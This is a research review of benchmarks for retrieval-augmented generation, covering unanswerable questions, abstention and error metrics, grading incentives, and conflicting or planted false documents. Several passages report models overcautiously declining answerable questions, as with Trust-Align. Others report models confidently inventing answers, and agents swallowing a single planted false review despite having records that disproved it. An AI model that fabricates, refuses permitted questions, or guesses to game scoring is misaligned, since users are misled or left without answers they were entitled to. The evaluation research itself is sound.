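An empty context is the easiest kind of unanswerable case to build, and can also be the easiest to recognise. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, told Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to answer from numbered documents, and it abstained on 99% of the questions when they supplied none. They also report that participants in a 2026 shared task on conversational question answering noticed that every unanswerable item came with an empty set of passages. A system could do well on those items just by checking whether it had received any passages.

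On-topic passages remove this shortcut. For *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues wrote 54 questions in Japanese about fictional companies, products and people, each with at least eight documents. They then made a second version of every question by removing the documents that contain the answer. The remaining documents share keywords with the question or the missing text, as real search results would. Because the companies are fictional, a model cannot know the answer from training, so any specific answer to the second version is invented. Itai and colleagues also wanted to test passages that break off partway through a definition or table, but wrote only three such questions, too few to measure anything.

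Deleting passages from the index tests more of the system, because it still runs its own search and can try again with different words. But the tester has to find every passage that contains the answer. If the index also includes a local newspaper report of the council's decision on the Eskerby repairs, deleting the council's minutes would not make the question unanswerable.

False-premise questions call for a different response. The best answer to the question about the fictional Judge Wilgarten would have been that no such judge exists. That answer is justified only if the system has good grounds, such as a complete list of judges. If the documents don't mention the judge, the system should report that it found nothing.

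SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, included questions that the accompanying passage could not answer. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) credit the 2024 benchmark RGB with bringing the idea to RAG under the name "negative rejection", meaning that the system should decline when the retrieved documents lack the answer. UAEval4RAG (2025) generates six types of unanswerable requests for a given database, including questions about news more recent than the database. It scores answerable and unanswerable requests jointly, since a change to a system may improve its handling of one and worsen its handling of the other. RefusalBench (2026) alters pairs of questions and passages to test whether a model knows when to decline. In its tests, models were often either overconfident or overcautious.

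In UAEval4RAG and RefusalBench, a model is supposed to answer only from the documents. Many products also let the model use what it learned in training, so it may not need to abstain when the documents lack the answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with questions that can't be answered from either the documents or the model's training.

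### Two rates instead of one

When a test set mixes answerable and null questions, a single error rate depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a system gives wrong answers to 5% of answerable questions and attempts 40% of null questions, where every attempt is an error. Its overall error rate is 8.5% if a tenth of the questions are null and 22.5% if half are.

- If 10% of the questions are null, the pooled error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.
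- If 30% are null, it is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%.

The system is the same in both cases, yet its error rate nearly doubles. Two separate rates avoid the problem:

- correct abstention rate = null questions on which the system abstains ÷ all null questions
- attempt rate = answerable questions that the system tries to answer ÷ all answerable questions.

Neither the abstention rate nor the attempt rate is very informative alone, because a system can get a perfect abstention rate by declining every question or a perfect attempt rate by answering every question. FACTS Grounding disqualifies evasive responses for a similar reason.

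Combining the rates into one score brings back some of the ambiguity. Thakur and colleagues also report a "balanced F1" score, which weights the two kinds of question equally. A system that never abstains scores 66.7 out of 100. One model, Qwen3-Next, abstained on only 13.0% of null questions and scored 69.4, which might look moderately good to a reader who didn't have the 66.7 for comparison.

The instructions can also shift both rates at once. In a side experiment, Thakur and colleagues gave six open-weight models one retrieved passage per question and the answer prompt from RefusalBench, which restricts them to the context. The models declined 93% to 99% of the null questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable questions. The models were not necessarily being too cautious under the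 first prompt. A question counted as answerable if the collection as a whole could answer it, but for more than half of these questions, the retrieved passage was not the one the question had been written from.

Responses are hard to sort into answers and abstentions because many do a bit of both. Khoeurn and colleagues use three categories: a clean refusal, an answer, and a hedge, which admits that evidence is missing but still offers related or speculative information. They wrote 100 questions about Korean policy reports, ten of them unanswerable. Their system, which runs five model-based agents in sequence, tended to hedge on the unanswerable questions. A simple RAG system refused them, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. Whether a hedge counts as an abstention therefore affects which system looks better. Ten questions are also too few to estimate either system's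 abstention rate precisely.

An error rate also depends on what one divides by. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 1,000 short factual questions from memory, without documents or search. It answered 28.6% correctly, declined 16.0% and got the remaining 55.4% wrong. Those results support three different error rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Error rate |
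|---|---|
| All questions | 55% |
| Questions it attempted | 66% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 78% |

The last figure measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. If the model began to decline questions that it would have answered correctly, this rate would fall, although the model would have become less useful. The rate among attempted questions would rise, and the rate among all questions would stay the same. A reader who sees only "hallucination rate" in a table cannot tell which of the three rates it is.

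### Asking about things that are newer than the documents

The difficulty for a benchmark like DeclineCraft is making sure that a model doesn't already know the answer. Thakur and colleagues address this by date, letting the systems search only the 2,642 pages that the wiki for the video game Minecraft had on 31 March 2025. They based 300 unanswerable questions on 170 pages that players created after that date, and 700 answerable questions on the older pages.

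To write a question, a model first invents a short scenario from the older pages, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. It then picks a related fact from a newer page and asks about it. A second model checks that the older pages do not contain the fact, and the researchers reviewed every unanswerable question by hand. The scenario leads the search to pages that are relevant but not enough to answer the question. When the researchers removed the scenario, the average abstention rate across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

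One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the item has been on the wiki only since July 2025, and the older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is not a recognized item and so provides zero points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, made up a value of eight.

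Thakur and colleagues call the Qwen reply a premise denial. Their strict rule does not count it as an abstention, because a model cannot infer that something doesn't exist from its absence in old pages. A lenient rule would count it, since the model at least did not accept the question as asked. They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without "thinking" (intermediate reasoning that the model writes before it answers), and the table gives averages over all 40 configurations.

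| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention, strict | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Correct abstention, lenient | 49.5% | 70.2% | 63.9% |
| Attempts on answerable questions | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Searching once led the models to attempt more of the answerable questions and abstain more often on the unanswerable ones, perhaps because search results can make it obvious that an answer is missing, as when they list four kinds of armor and copper is not among them. Letting a model decide whether to search again reduced abstention by ten percentage points, while accuracy rose by less than one point.

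The questions about the Sulfur Cube, a creature from the newer pages, show how more searching can hurt. Asked for its "archetypes", of which there are twelve, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B invented three when it had no documents. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, identified the two as the same creature and listed three sizes. Repeated searching adds text as well as new queries, and more text seems to be part of the problem. For 11 models, increasing a single search from five passages to ten lowered the abstention rate from 56.8% to 51.7%, compared with 44.9% for repeated searching.

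The choice between the strict and lenient rules changes some of the conclusions. Under the strict rule, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of null questions after one search and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Under the lenient rule, they were nearly equal, at 72.0% and 73.9%. Without retrieval, thinking mostly led models to say that what they were asked about doesn't exist instead of saying that they didn't know. As a result, thinking significantly reduced strict abstention in 8 of the 13 models and raised it in none, while under the lenient rule it reduced abstention in three and raised it in five.

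The strict rule seems right for a game, a body of law or a product range that keeps changing. It is less clearly right when the user wants to know what a particular edition contains. The prompt did not say that the game might include newer items, so some models' answers may have been about the game as documented. Thakur and colleagues say they have not tested whether such a warning would reduce the denials.

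Some of the "unanswerable" questions could also be guessed. GPT-OSS 120B got 19.8% of them right without documents, although its training data end in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It must have guessed from older rules, for example by assuming that a copper tool works like an iron one. The benchmark counts these guesses as failures, which is reasonable because the model could not have known that the old rules still applied. A model judge sorted all the responses, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70. A more serious limit is that all the questions come from one wiki about one game.

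### When the answer is there but not on the list

Dates make it fairly clear which DeclineCraft questions the collection cannot answer. In most benchmarks, however, the same question may be answerable with one system's search results and unanswerable with another's, so someone has to decide whether abstaining was right for each set of retrieved passages. Testing several systems on hundreds of questions produces thousands of these sets, far too many for people to read.

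Many benchmarks list the passages known to answer each question, often called gold passages. As a shortcut, evaluators label the context insufficient if it contains none of these passages, then mark a system correct if it abstains and wrong if it answers.

Kochergin and Konovalov found an example of how this fails. A user asks why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars. One retrieved passage explains that the meter relies on an enzyme, glucose oxidase, which is "very specific for only D-glucose". The benchmark labels this passage irrelevant, even though the gold passage, which the search did not return, contains the same text word for word. The shortcut therefore counts a correct answer based on the retrieved passage as an error and treats declining to answer as correct.

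To find out how common such cases are, they took 858 questions from RECOR, a set of conversations on subjects such as law, medicine and biology. They ran four search methods of increasing quality and kept the five best passages from each. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when gold passages appear near the top of the first ten results. Microsoft's phi-4 model then judged whether each set of five passages supported the core of a reference answer fully, partly or not at all.

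The result depends on what share of the contexts without a gold passage really lack the answer, which is the precision of the shortcut. This calculation leaves out contexts with partial support.

| Search method | nDCG@10 | Contexts without a gold passage | Of these, contexts with the answer | Precision, phi-4 | Precision, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the latest question | .18 | 72% | 28% | .68 | .70 |
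| Keywords from the whole conversation | .44 | 35% | 45% | .44 | .62 |
| Several expanded keyword searches, combined | .55 | 23% | 68% | .18 | .23 |
| The same, plus embeddings | .59 | 18% | 72% | .10 | .21 |

Treating every context without a gold passage as lacking the answer is right about two-thirds of the time with the weakest search method, but usually wrong with the strongest. Better search finds the answer more often, so fewer contexts lack it. With the weakest method, phi-4 classified 386 contexts as lacking the answer, compared with 42 for the strongest. The strongest method produced about 158 contexts without a gold passage, but phi-4 found the answer in another passage for about 114 of them. A system that declined to answer in all 158 cases would get a perfect abstention score under this shortcut, even though most of those contexts contained the answer.

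The overlooked answers were usually close to the gold passages. For the third search method, 41% of them were in passages collected for the benchmark as tempting wrong results for the same question. Another 19% were in gold passages for a different question in the conversation, 14% in near-copies of a gold passage and 13% in a neighbouring part of the same page.

An obvious objection is that phi-4 may be too generous to passages that are merely on the right topic. A stronger search returns more of these, so a generous judge would produce the same pattern. Kochergin and Konovalov checked this in several ways:

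- **Copies.** A program looked for near-copies of gold passages without any judge. It found them in 1.6% of the contexts that lacked a gold passage under the weakest method, 16.4% under the third and 9.5% under the fourth. These are certain errors of the shortcut, but they account for only a fraction of the total.
- **Mismatched passages.** They paired each question with passages retrieved for a different conversation in the same field. Phi-4 found the answer in 4.1% of these and a second judge, Qwen3-14B, in none, so the judges do not simply approve everything. The passages were not about the same question, however, so this does not rule out generosity towards closely related text.
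- **Blind audit.** Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled 250 contexts without knowing which search method had produced them or whether they contained a gold passage. Its labels also show a steep fall in precision, from .70 to .21. No person took part in this audit. Two runs of the model agreed on 97% of the contexts, which shows that it is consistent but not that it is right.
- **Reader check.** Qwen3-4B answered questions from the contexts that lacked a gold passage under the first three methods. Where phi-4 had found the answer, it was right 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 23% to 30% where phi-4 had found none. With no documents at all, it was right 1% of the time.

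The last figure is less informative than it looks, because Qwen3-4B almost always abstains when it has no documents, whether or not it could answer the question. The comparison between the two kinds of context is better evidence because the model had passages to read in both cases. This comparison suggests that phi-4's labels reflect a real difference, though they are clearly imperfect.

The problem also occurs in MTRAG, another set of conversations, where human annotators chose the gold passages and nobody collected tempting wrong results. Precision fell from .72 with the weakest search to .50 with the strongest. This drop is much smaller than in RECOR, but with the strongest search, half of the cases the shortcut flags are still wrong.

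These errors can change the conclusions of a study. Kochergin and Konovalov listed 258 comparisons that a researcher might report, such as whether one model refuses more than another. Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them, and 13 reversed outright. The shortcut also made the search engine's relevance score look like the best way to detect an insufficient context, although that score is a weak indicator of whether the text answers the question. The answering model's own estimate of whether it could answer did better than the relevance score when the labels were based on content.

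The exact figures are uncertain because the judges all saw the reference answer, their agreement on individual contexts was only fair to moderate, and the answering models were small. For one strong MTRAG search method, over half of the overlooked answers were only in passages that no human annotator had seen for that question. The figures also depend on how partly supported answers are treated. If they count as insufficient, precision on RECOR falls from .72 to .28 instead of from .68 to .10. But every judge and the audit found a large decline, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

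The alternative is to label each context by its content, regardless of which passages the benchmark's creators listed. Joren and colleagues (2025) define a context as "sufficient" if it contains enough to answer the question, and use a language model to apply the definition. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend the same approach, but with model judges from more than one developer, tested first on mismatched passages. This removes an error that grows as the search improves. The judges introduce errors of their own, but these can at least be estimated by having people read a sample.

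### Why tests reward guessing

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator has to decide how many points an abstention is worth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluators have made the wrong choice, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under this rule, a model that is only 5% sure of an answer should still guess, because a guess earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns none.

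They propose a penalty for wrong answers, tied to a confidence threshold t that the instructions state openly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer costs 0.8/0.2 = 4 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 point from answering and should abstain. One that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points and should answer. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2 points, but the formula yields 3.)

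Kalai and colleagues think that adding more hallucination tests will not remove the incentive to guess. They compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on every right-or-wrong test, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. A developer who cares about those rankings will prefer the model that guesses, however good a few specialised tests may be. They therefore want established benchmarks, including the software repair test SWE-bench, to adopt penalties for wrong answers. Search does not remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search fails to find a clear answer.

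The DeclineCraft results fit this account. Across the 40 configurations with one search, newer models tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.60 with release date), but correct abstention had almost no correlation with release date (−0.03). One would expect this if developers had been working mainly on what the tests reward. It is weak evidence about the cause, though, because many other things changed between older and newer models. The proof by Kalai and colleagues concerns the best strategy for a test-taker who wants points, not how much of the guessing in actual models comes from right-or-wrong grading.

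Stating a rule may also be insufficient. The DeclineCraft prompt instructed models to refuse if neither the context nor their own knowledge contained the answer, but after one search they still failed to abstain correctly on more than 40% of the null questions. A penalty only helps if the model can estimate its own chance of being right and can distinguish a missing fact from a false premise.

Training a model to abstain can make it decline too often. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to answer from documents and otherwise refuse, abstained on 89.3% of the null questions in DeclineCraft, up from 35.7% before that training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and it was hardly more accurate on those it attempted. Thakur and colleagues note that its training did not allow for answers from memory, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Still, it shows that a model can abstain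 far more often without getting much better at deciding when to abstain. A penalty of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose would at least reveal this, because a model would miss a point it could probably have earned each time it refused unnecessarily.

They concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a simplification, since some errors are worse than others and a model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail or asking a question. They still think giving credit for one kind of honesty is better than giving none.

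### Three products and 18 missing answers

Do Rosario and colleagues applied this kind of scoring to three commercial products: OpenAI's file search, Google's equivalent for Gemini, and CustomGPT.ai. They reused the 1,000 factual questions from their test of answering from memory, collected one web page for each question, and uploaded all the pages to each product. They then asked each product every question three times. Judge models from three developers graded the answers by majority vote.

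For 18 of the questions, the collected page turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions as "canaries" instead of replacing the pages. They count any answer to a canary as a violation, even a true one, because the product has not relied on the documents. In the table, the share of answerable questions that each product declined is calculated from the study's totals.

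| Product | Right, all questions | Right when it answered | Answerable questions declined | Canaries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | about 2% | 22.2% |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | under 1% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | about 10% | 16.7% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they declined at different rates, from 0.2% of all questions for Gemini to 11.1% for CustomGPT.ai. Gemini ranks first on ordinary accuracy. Under a penalty of four points for each wrong answer or answered canary, OpenAI leads with 0.862 points per question, followed by Gemini with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai with 0.767. OpenAI stays first at every penalty from one to nine, but CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at nine.

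Whether Gemini's behavior is a fault depends on what the user wants. It answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. Someone with a trivia question would welcome the correct answers, but a lawyer asking what a client's contract contains would not want an answer from the model's memory, even a correct one. Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same behavior to produce fabrications when the documents are private, because the model could not have learned the facts in training. This is plausible, but they tested only public facts.

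The researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, one of the three vendors, and their product does best on the canary rate. They disclose the connection and have released their logs, and their product comes last on their main score. CustomGPT.ai was also at a disadvantage because only the other two products received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer. It accepts no such instruction with each request. Gemini was at a disadvantage too, because usage limits on Google's larger model meant that it ran on a Flash model, one of the smaller ones.

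The sample of canaries is small, and the researchers found them by accident. CustomGPT.ai leads OpenAI by only one question, three against four, which is no evidence of a difference. Gemini's rate is far too high to be due to chance. The results on RECOR are a reason for some caution about the canary label. The paper attributes each missing answer to the page collected for that question, but one of the other 999 pages might contain it. That is much less likely for 1,000 unrelated trivia questions than for passages from the same conversation.

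CustomGPT.ai declined answerable questions 289 times, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources. By the standard of sufficient context, it was right to abstain in those 258 cases because it had nothing to answer from, but it still failed the user, whose uploaded documents contained the answer. The product needed a better search, since making the model more willing to answer would only have encouraged it to guess.

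## Questions on which the documents disagree

Search can also return passages that disagree, such as two that give different dates for the same event or opposite views on whether a treatment works. A system that picks one answer and cites its passage has invented nothing, and a reader who follows the citation will find that the passage supports the claim. Benchmarks with conflicting documents test whether the system notices the disagreement and handles it well. The right way to handle it depends on why the documents disagree.

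### Why sources disagree

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts conflicts by cause and specifies what a good answer does in each case. The first four rows of the table follow this scheme, which includes ambiguity in a wider category where all the answers can be true at once. The last row covers conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training.

| Cause | Example | What a good answer does | Scoring rule |
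|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Two men called Michael Jordan were born in 1963 and 1956 | Gives both years and says who is who | Every valid answer must appear |
| Outdated information | Web pages list 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Gives the latest figure and may mention older ones | The current answer must appear, and old figures must not look like a live dispute |
| Misinformation | One page gives a television season's finale date as its release date | Gives the right date and disregards the false one | The right answer must appear without the false one |
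| Disagreement among experts | Sources differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describes the debate neutrally | An answer that takes one side fails |
| Document against training | Someone has altered the maximum dose on a drug information page | Keeps to the right dose, whichever source it came from | Only the right value counts |

Annotators distinguished ambiguity from real disagreement by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. For example, a bus may be faster than a car in one city and slower in another, so sources that differ on which is faster are compatible. Differences in detail, such as "April 1912" and "10 April 1912", do not count as conflicts.

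A response that suits one kind of conflict between documents can be wrong for another. Asked when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, a model answered that it premiered on 4 April 2017 and "was released" on 30 May, with a citation for each date. The second date was that of the finale, and Cattan and colleagues mark the answer wrong because it tries to reconcile a correct source with a mistaken one. Giving both dates would have been right if the question had been ambiguous.

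For the last row of the table, benchmarks contradict each other about what a model should do. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, first without a document and then with one that they had often altered. They define two error rates for the answers given with a document:

- context bias = the share of wrong answers when the document is wrong but the model had answered correctly from memory
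- prior bias = the share of wrong answers when the document is right but the model had answered incorrectly from memory.

A model that ignored every document would have no context bias but a very high prior bias, so both measures are needed. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When only the document was right, both models used its answer about 90% of the time. Models accepted large alterations less often than small ones, and they adopted the document's answer more often when they had been less confident in their first answer. Under the rules of FACTS Grounding, however, following the altered document would be correct, so a low context bias would count as a fault.

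### Planting a conflict or finding one

Editing documents is the easier way to create conflicts. Wu and colleagues multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and had a model alter names, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface". This produces thousands of items with a known right answer, as long as the original document was correct. But most planted contradictions are obvious once the two passages are side by side, while real ones can take some reasoning to detect.

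*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) uses real contradictions, taken from passages that Wikipedia editors had tagged as inconsistent. Annotators checked 261 tags, found 130 valid, and wrote 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages. They spent about half an hour per tag. In 36% of the questions, finding the contradiction requires reasoning. For instance, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives only figures from which the reader must calculate it.

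Because both passages come from Wikipedia, an answer counts as correct only if it gives both versions, makes clear that they conflict and does not favour either. It is partially correct if it gives only one version or favours one. People graded the answers of five models to a sample of 48 questions. With an ordinary prompt, no model was fully correct more than 10.4% of the time. When instructed to take contradictions into account, Llama 3 70B improved from 10.4% to 43.8%, but GPT-4 only from 6.3% to 10.4%.

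Hou and colleagues also tested for false alarms by editing the passages to remove the contradictions and asking the models whether any remained. GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as consistent and made up a conflict for the rest. A benchmark that contains only conflicts would reward a system that always reports one, so benchmarks also need consistent documents as a control.

Natural misinformation is especially hard to collect. Cattan and colleagues found only five cases among 458 search queries, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages low. Most tests of misinformation therefore rely on planted errors. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used both planted and natural conflicts and found them about equally hard on its main measures, which gives some support for using planted ones. Its 309 conflict cases are based on queries from business system logs. The best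 of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, recognised the conflict in 44.3% of cases, compared with 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.5% for GPT-4.1. All 13 did better on cases whose instructions included rules for handling evidence, though Miao and colleagues did not assign those instructions at random.

### Two right answers and a planted wrong one

Real search results can contain several kinds of conflict at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called RAMDocs to reproduce this. It has 500 ambiguous questions with one to three valid answers each (2.20 on average). The average question comes with 5.53 documents: 3.84 that support a valid answer, 0.61 in which the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and 1.08 that are irrelevant or of low quality. Responses are scored by exact match, which requires every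 valid answer and none of the wrong answers that the researchers inserted.

The researchers also proposed a method called MADAM-RAG, in which separate copies of the model each answer from a single document. Another copy, the aggregator, compares these answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. The first copies then read the aggregator's response and may revise their answers. This repeats until none of them changes its answer, or for at most three rounds. The researchers designed the method to keep a valid answer that appears in only one document from being lost among the others.

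| Model | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.60 | 31.80 | 34.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.60 | 20.80 | 26.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.00 | 13.00 | 28.00 |

Astute RAG is an earlier method that groups the documents with passages the model writes from memory and then selects the most reliable group. The best score without MADAM-RAG was 32.60, so that system failed about two-thirds of the questions. With Llama, MADAM-RAG gained 1.8 points, which is nine questions out of 500 and could be chance. The gain with Qwen is more convincing. Three rounds of MADAM-RAG on an average question take about 20 calls to the model instead of one.

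In a separate test on 200 questions with two valid answers, Wang and colleagues gave one answer a single supporting document and varied the number for the other from one to three. As the imbalance grew, the score for putting all the documents in one prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to drop the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's score changed less. False documents lowered scores far more. When each valid answer had one supporting document, adding as many as three that promoted the same wrong answer cut the scores of both other methods by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it remained the highest.

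This last test may not measure how well a system weighs evidence. If three documents support the wrong answer and one supports each valid answer, the text may offer no reason to reject the majority, and a model has to rely on what it already knows. When the text does offer a reason, it is easy to miss, as the worked example in the researchers' prompt shows. One document gives the basketball player's year of birth as 1963, and another, which the researchers altered, gives 1998. A third mentions that he won a college championship in 1982, which rules out 1998, but the example describes this document as containing nothing useful.

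Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed the influence of memory by using fictional people and organisations. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that differed in one fact and attributed each table to a source. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Repeating the text swayed the models more than adding a source did. When the table from a single social media user appeared twice, all the models switched to that user's version, although the copy added no evidence. When the researchers instead attributed a single table to two social media users, the models stayed with the government's version.

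A single false document can be enough to mislead an agent if it is easier to use than the true ones. *DRNOISE* (2026) presents 100 tasks for agents that search a collection in several steps. One task is to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document identifies that supplier on its own, so the agent has to combine certificate and delivery records. A second version of the task adds a short trade review that names the wrong supplier.

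| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents still had the records and had shown that they could use them. Those that adopted the false answer tended to search less and read fewer records, and some had already retrieved text that disproved it. In a different agent framework, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 48 points instead of 66, so the size of the effect depends partly on the software around the model.

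### Telling the model what kind of conflict it has

The dataset in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* tests whether models adjust their answers to the reason the documents conflict. Its 458 queries come from existing question sets, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled every query independently and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. They found no conflict in 161 cases, compatible answers in 115, conflicting opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five.

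Responses receive three scores. The first is the share of factual sentences that the search results support. The second, for the 228 questions with a single right answer, is whether the response contains that answer. The third is whether the response does what the conflict type requires, according to a judge model that matched human judgements on 89 of 100 examples. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking under three prompts.

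| | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the type first | Prompt states the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected behavior, all queries | 68.3% | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Sentences supported | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.8% |

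Averaged over the models tested, giving the model the correct type raised expected behavior by 24 points. Having the model predict the type first raised it by 9 points, and having it predict the type and answer in one step raised it by 5.5. The 24-point gain is an upper limit, because a real system wouldn't have the type in advance. It may also be somewhat inflated, since the model can infer something from the type about how the judge will grade it.

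Answers improved most when the documents contained conflicting opinions. With the ordinary prompt, models often presented only one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one. Support for individual sentences hardly changed between the three prompts, so a benchmark that measured only support would have missed the improvement.

Predicting the type is still difficult. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the classification on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model think for longer lowered its accuracy to 66.7%. Every system did badly on misinformation, but the test had only four such queries, too few to measure how badly.

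### Perfect citations for one side

Suppose someone asks when the Alder Street library in Eskerby first opened, and search returns four new passages:

- **G**, tourist guide, 2019: "The Alder Street library opened in 1994."
- **H**, local history blog, 2020: "Alder Street library, opened 1994."
- **I**, estate agent's advertisement, 2022: "The flat is opposite the library, which opened in 1994."
- **J**, council minutes, May 1996: "The mayor opened the new Alder Street library on Monday."

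The minutes are more reliable because the council wrote them at the time. The other three sources are much later and may have copied one another. An answer of "1994" that cites the tourist guide still has perfect citation recall and precision, because the guide fully supports it and both measures are calculated only from the passages an answer cites.

An extra score could give one point for reporting both dates, one for citing a source for each and one for weighing the sources. The table compares this score with two stricter rules: the single key, which accepts only an answer that settles on 1996, and the neutral rule from WikiContradict.

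| Answer | Recall | Precision | Extra score | Single key | Neutral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1994 (G)." | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/3 | Wrong | Partially correct |
| "It opened in 1996 (J)." | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/3 | Right | Partially correct |
| "A tourist guide gives 1994 (G). Council minutes give 1996 (J)." | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/3 | Wrong | Correct |
| "Council minutes give 1996 (J). A tourist guide gives 1994 (G). The minutes are more reliable because the council wrote them at the time." | 2/3 | 2/2 | 3/3 | Right | Partially correct |

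The last answer is the most useful, but it has the lowest recall. The sentence that weighs the sources counts as unsupported because no passage states that the minutes are more reliable. Optimising for recall would train the system to leave that sentence out.

The extra score is also flawed, because it gives the correct answer "1996" no more credit than "1994", so it needs to be combined with a measure of correctness wherever the right answer is known. A simpler grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) sorts answers by whether the sources were consistent, the agent mentioned a conflict, or the agent missed one. Both longer answers in the table would pass, and both short ones would count as missing the conflict.

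Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, automated a check for one-sided answers. A model splits the answer into claims and compares each claim with every document separately. If D⁺ is the set of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the set that contradict it, a claim is in conflict when neither set is empty. The two scores, for which lower is better, are

- count score = claims in conflict ÷ all claims
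- ratio score = the average over all claims of |D⁻| ÷ (|D⁺| + |D⁻|).

Both short answers about the library have a count score of 1, so the check detects what recall and precision miss. But the ratio scores are 1/4 for "1994" and 3/4 for "1996", which makes the less reliable date look better. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents as equally trustworthy. They also suspect that it penalises answers of the form "A reports X; B reports Y", because each half may count as a separate claim that another document contradicts.

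In the main test, three models wrote short reports from passages that contradicted each other on 100 contested topics. The share of claims in conflict was 51.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 52.7% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 53.9% for Qwen3 32B. Detailed instructions to hedge and to attribute claims lowered this share by less than two points for the GPT models and raised it for Qwen3. Some of this may be due to the problem with attributed claims, so the result is not strong evidence that the instructions failed.

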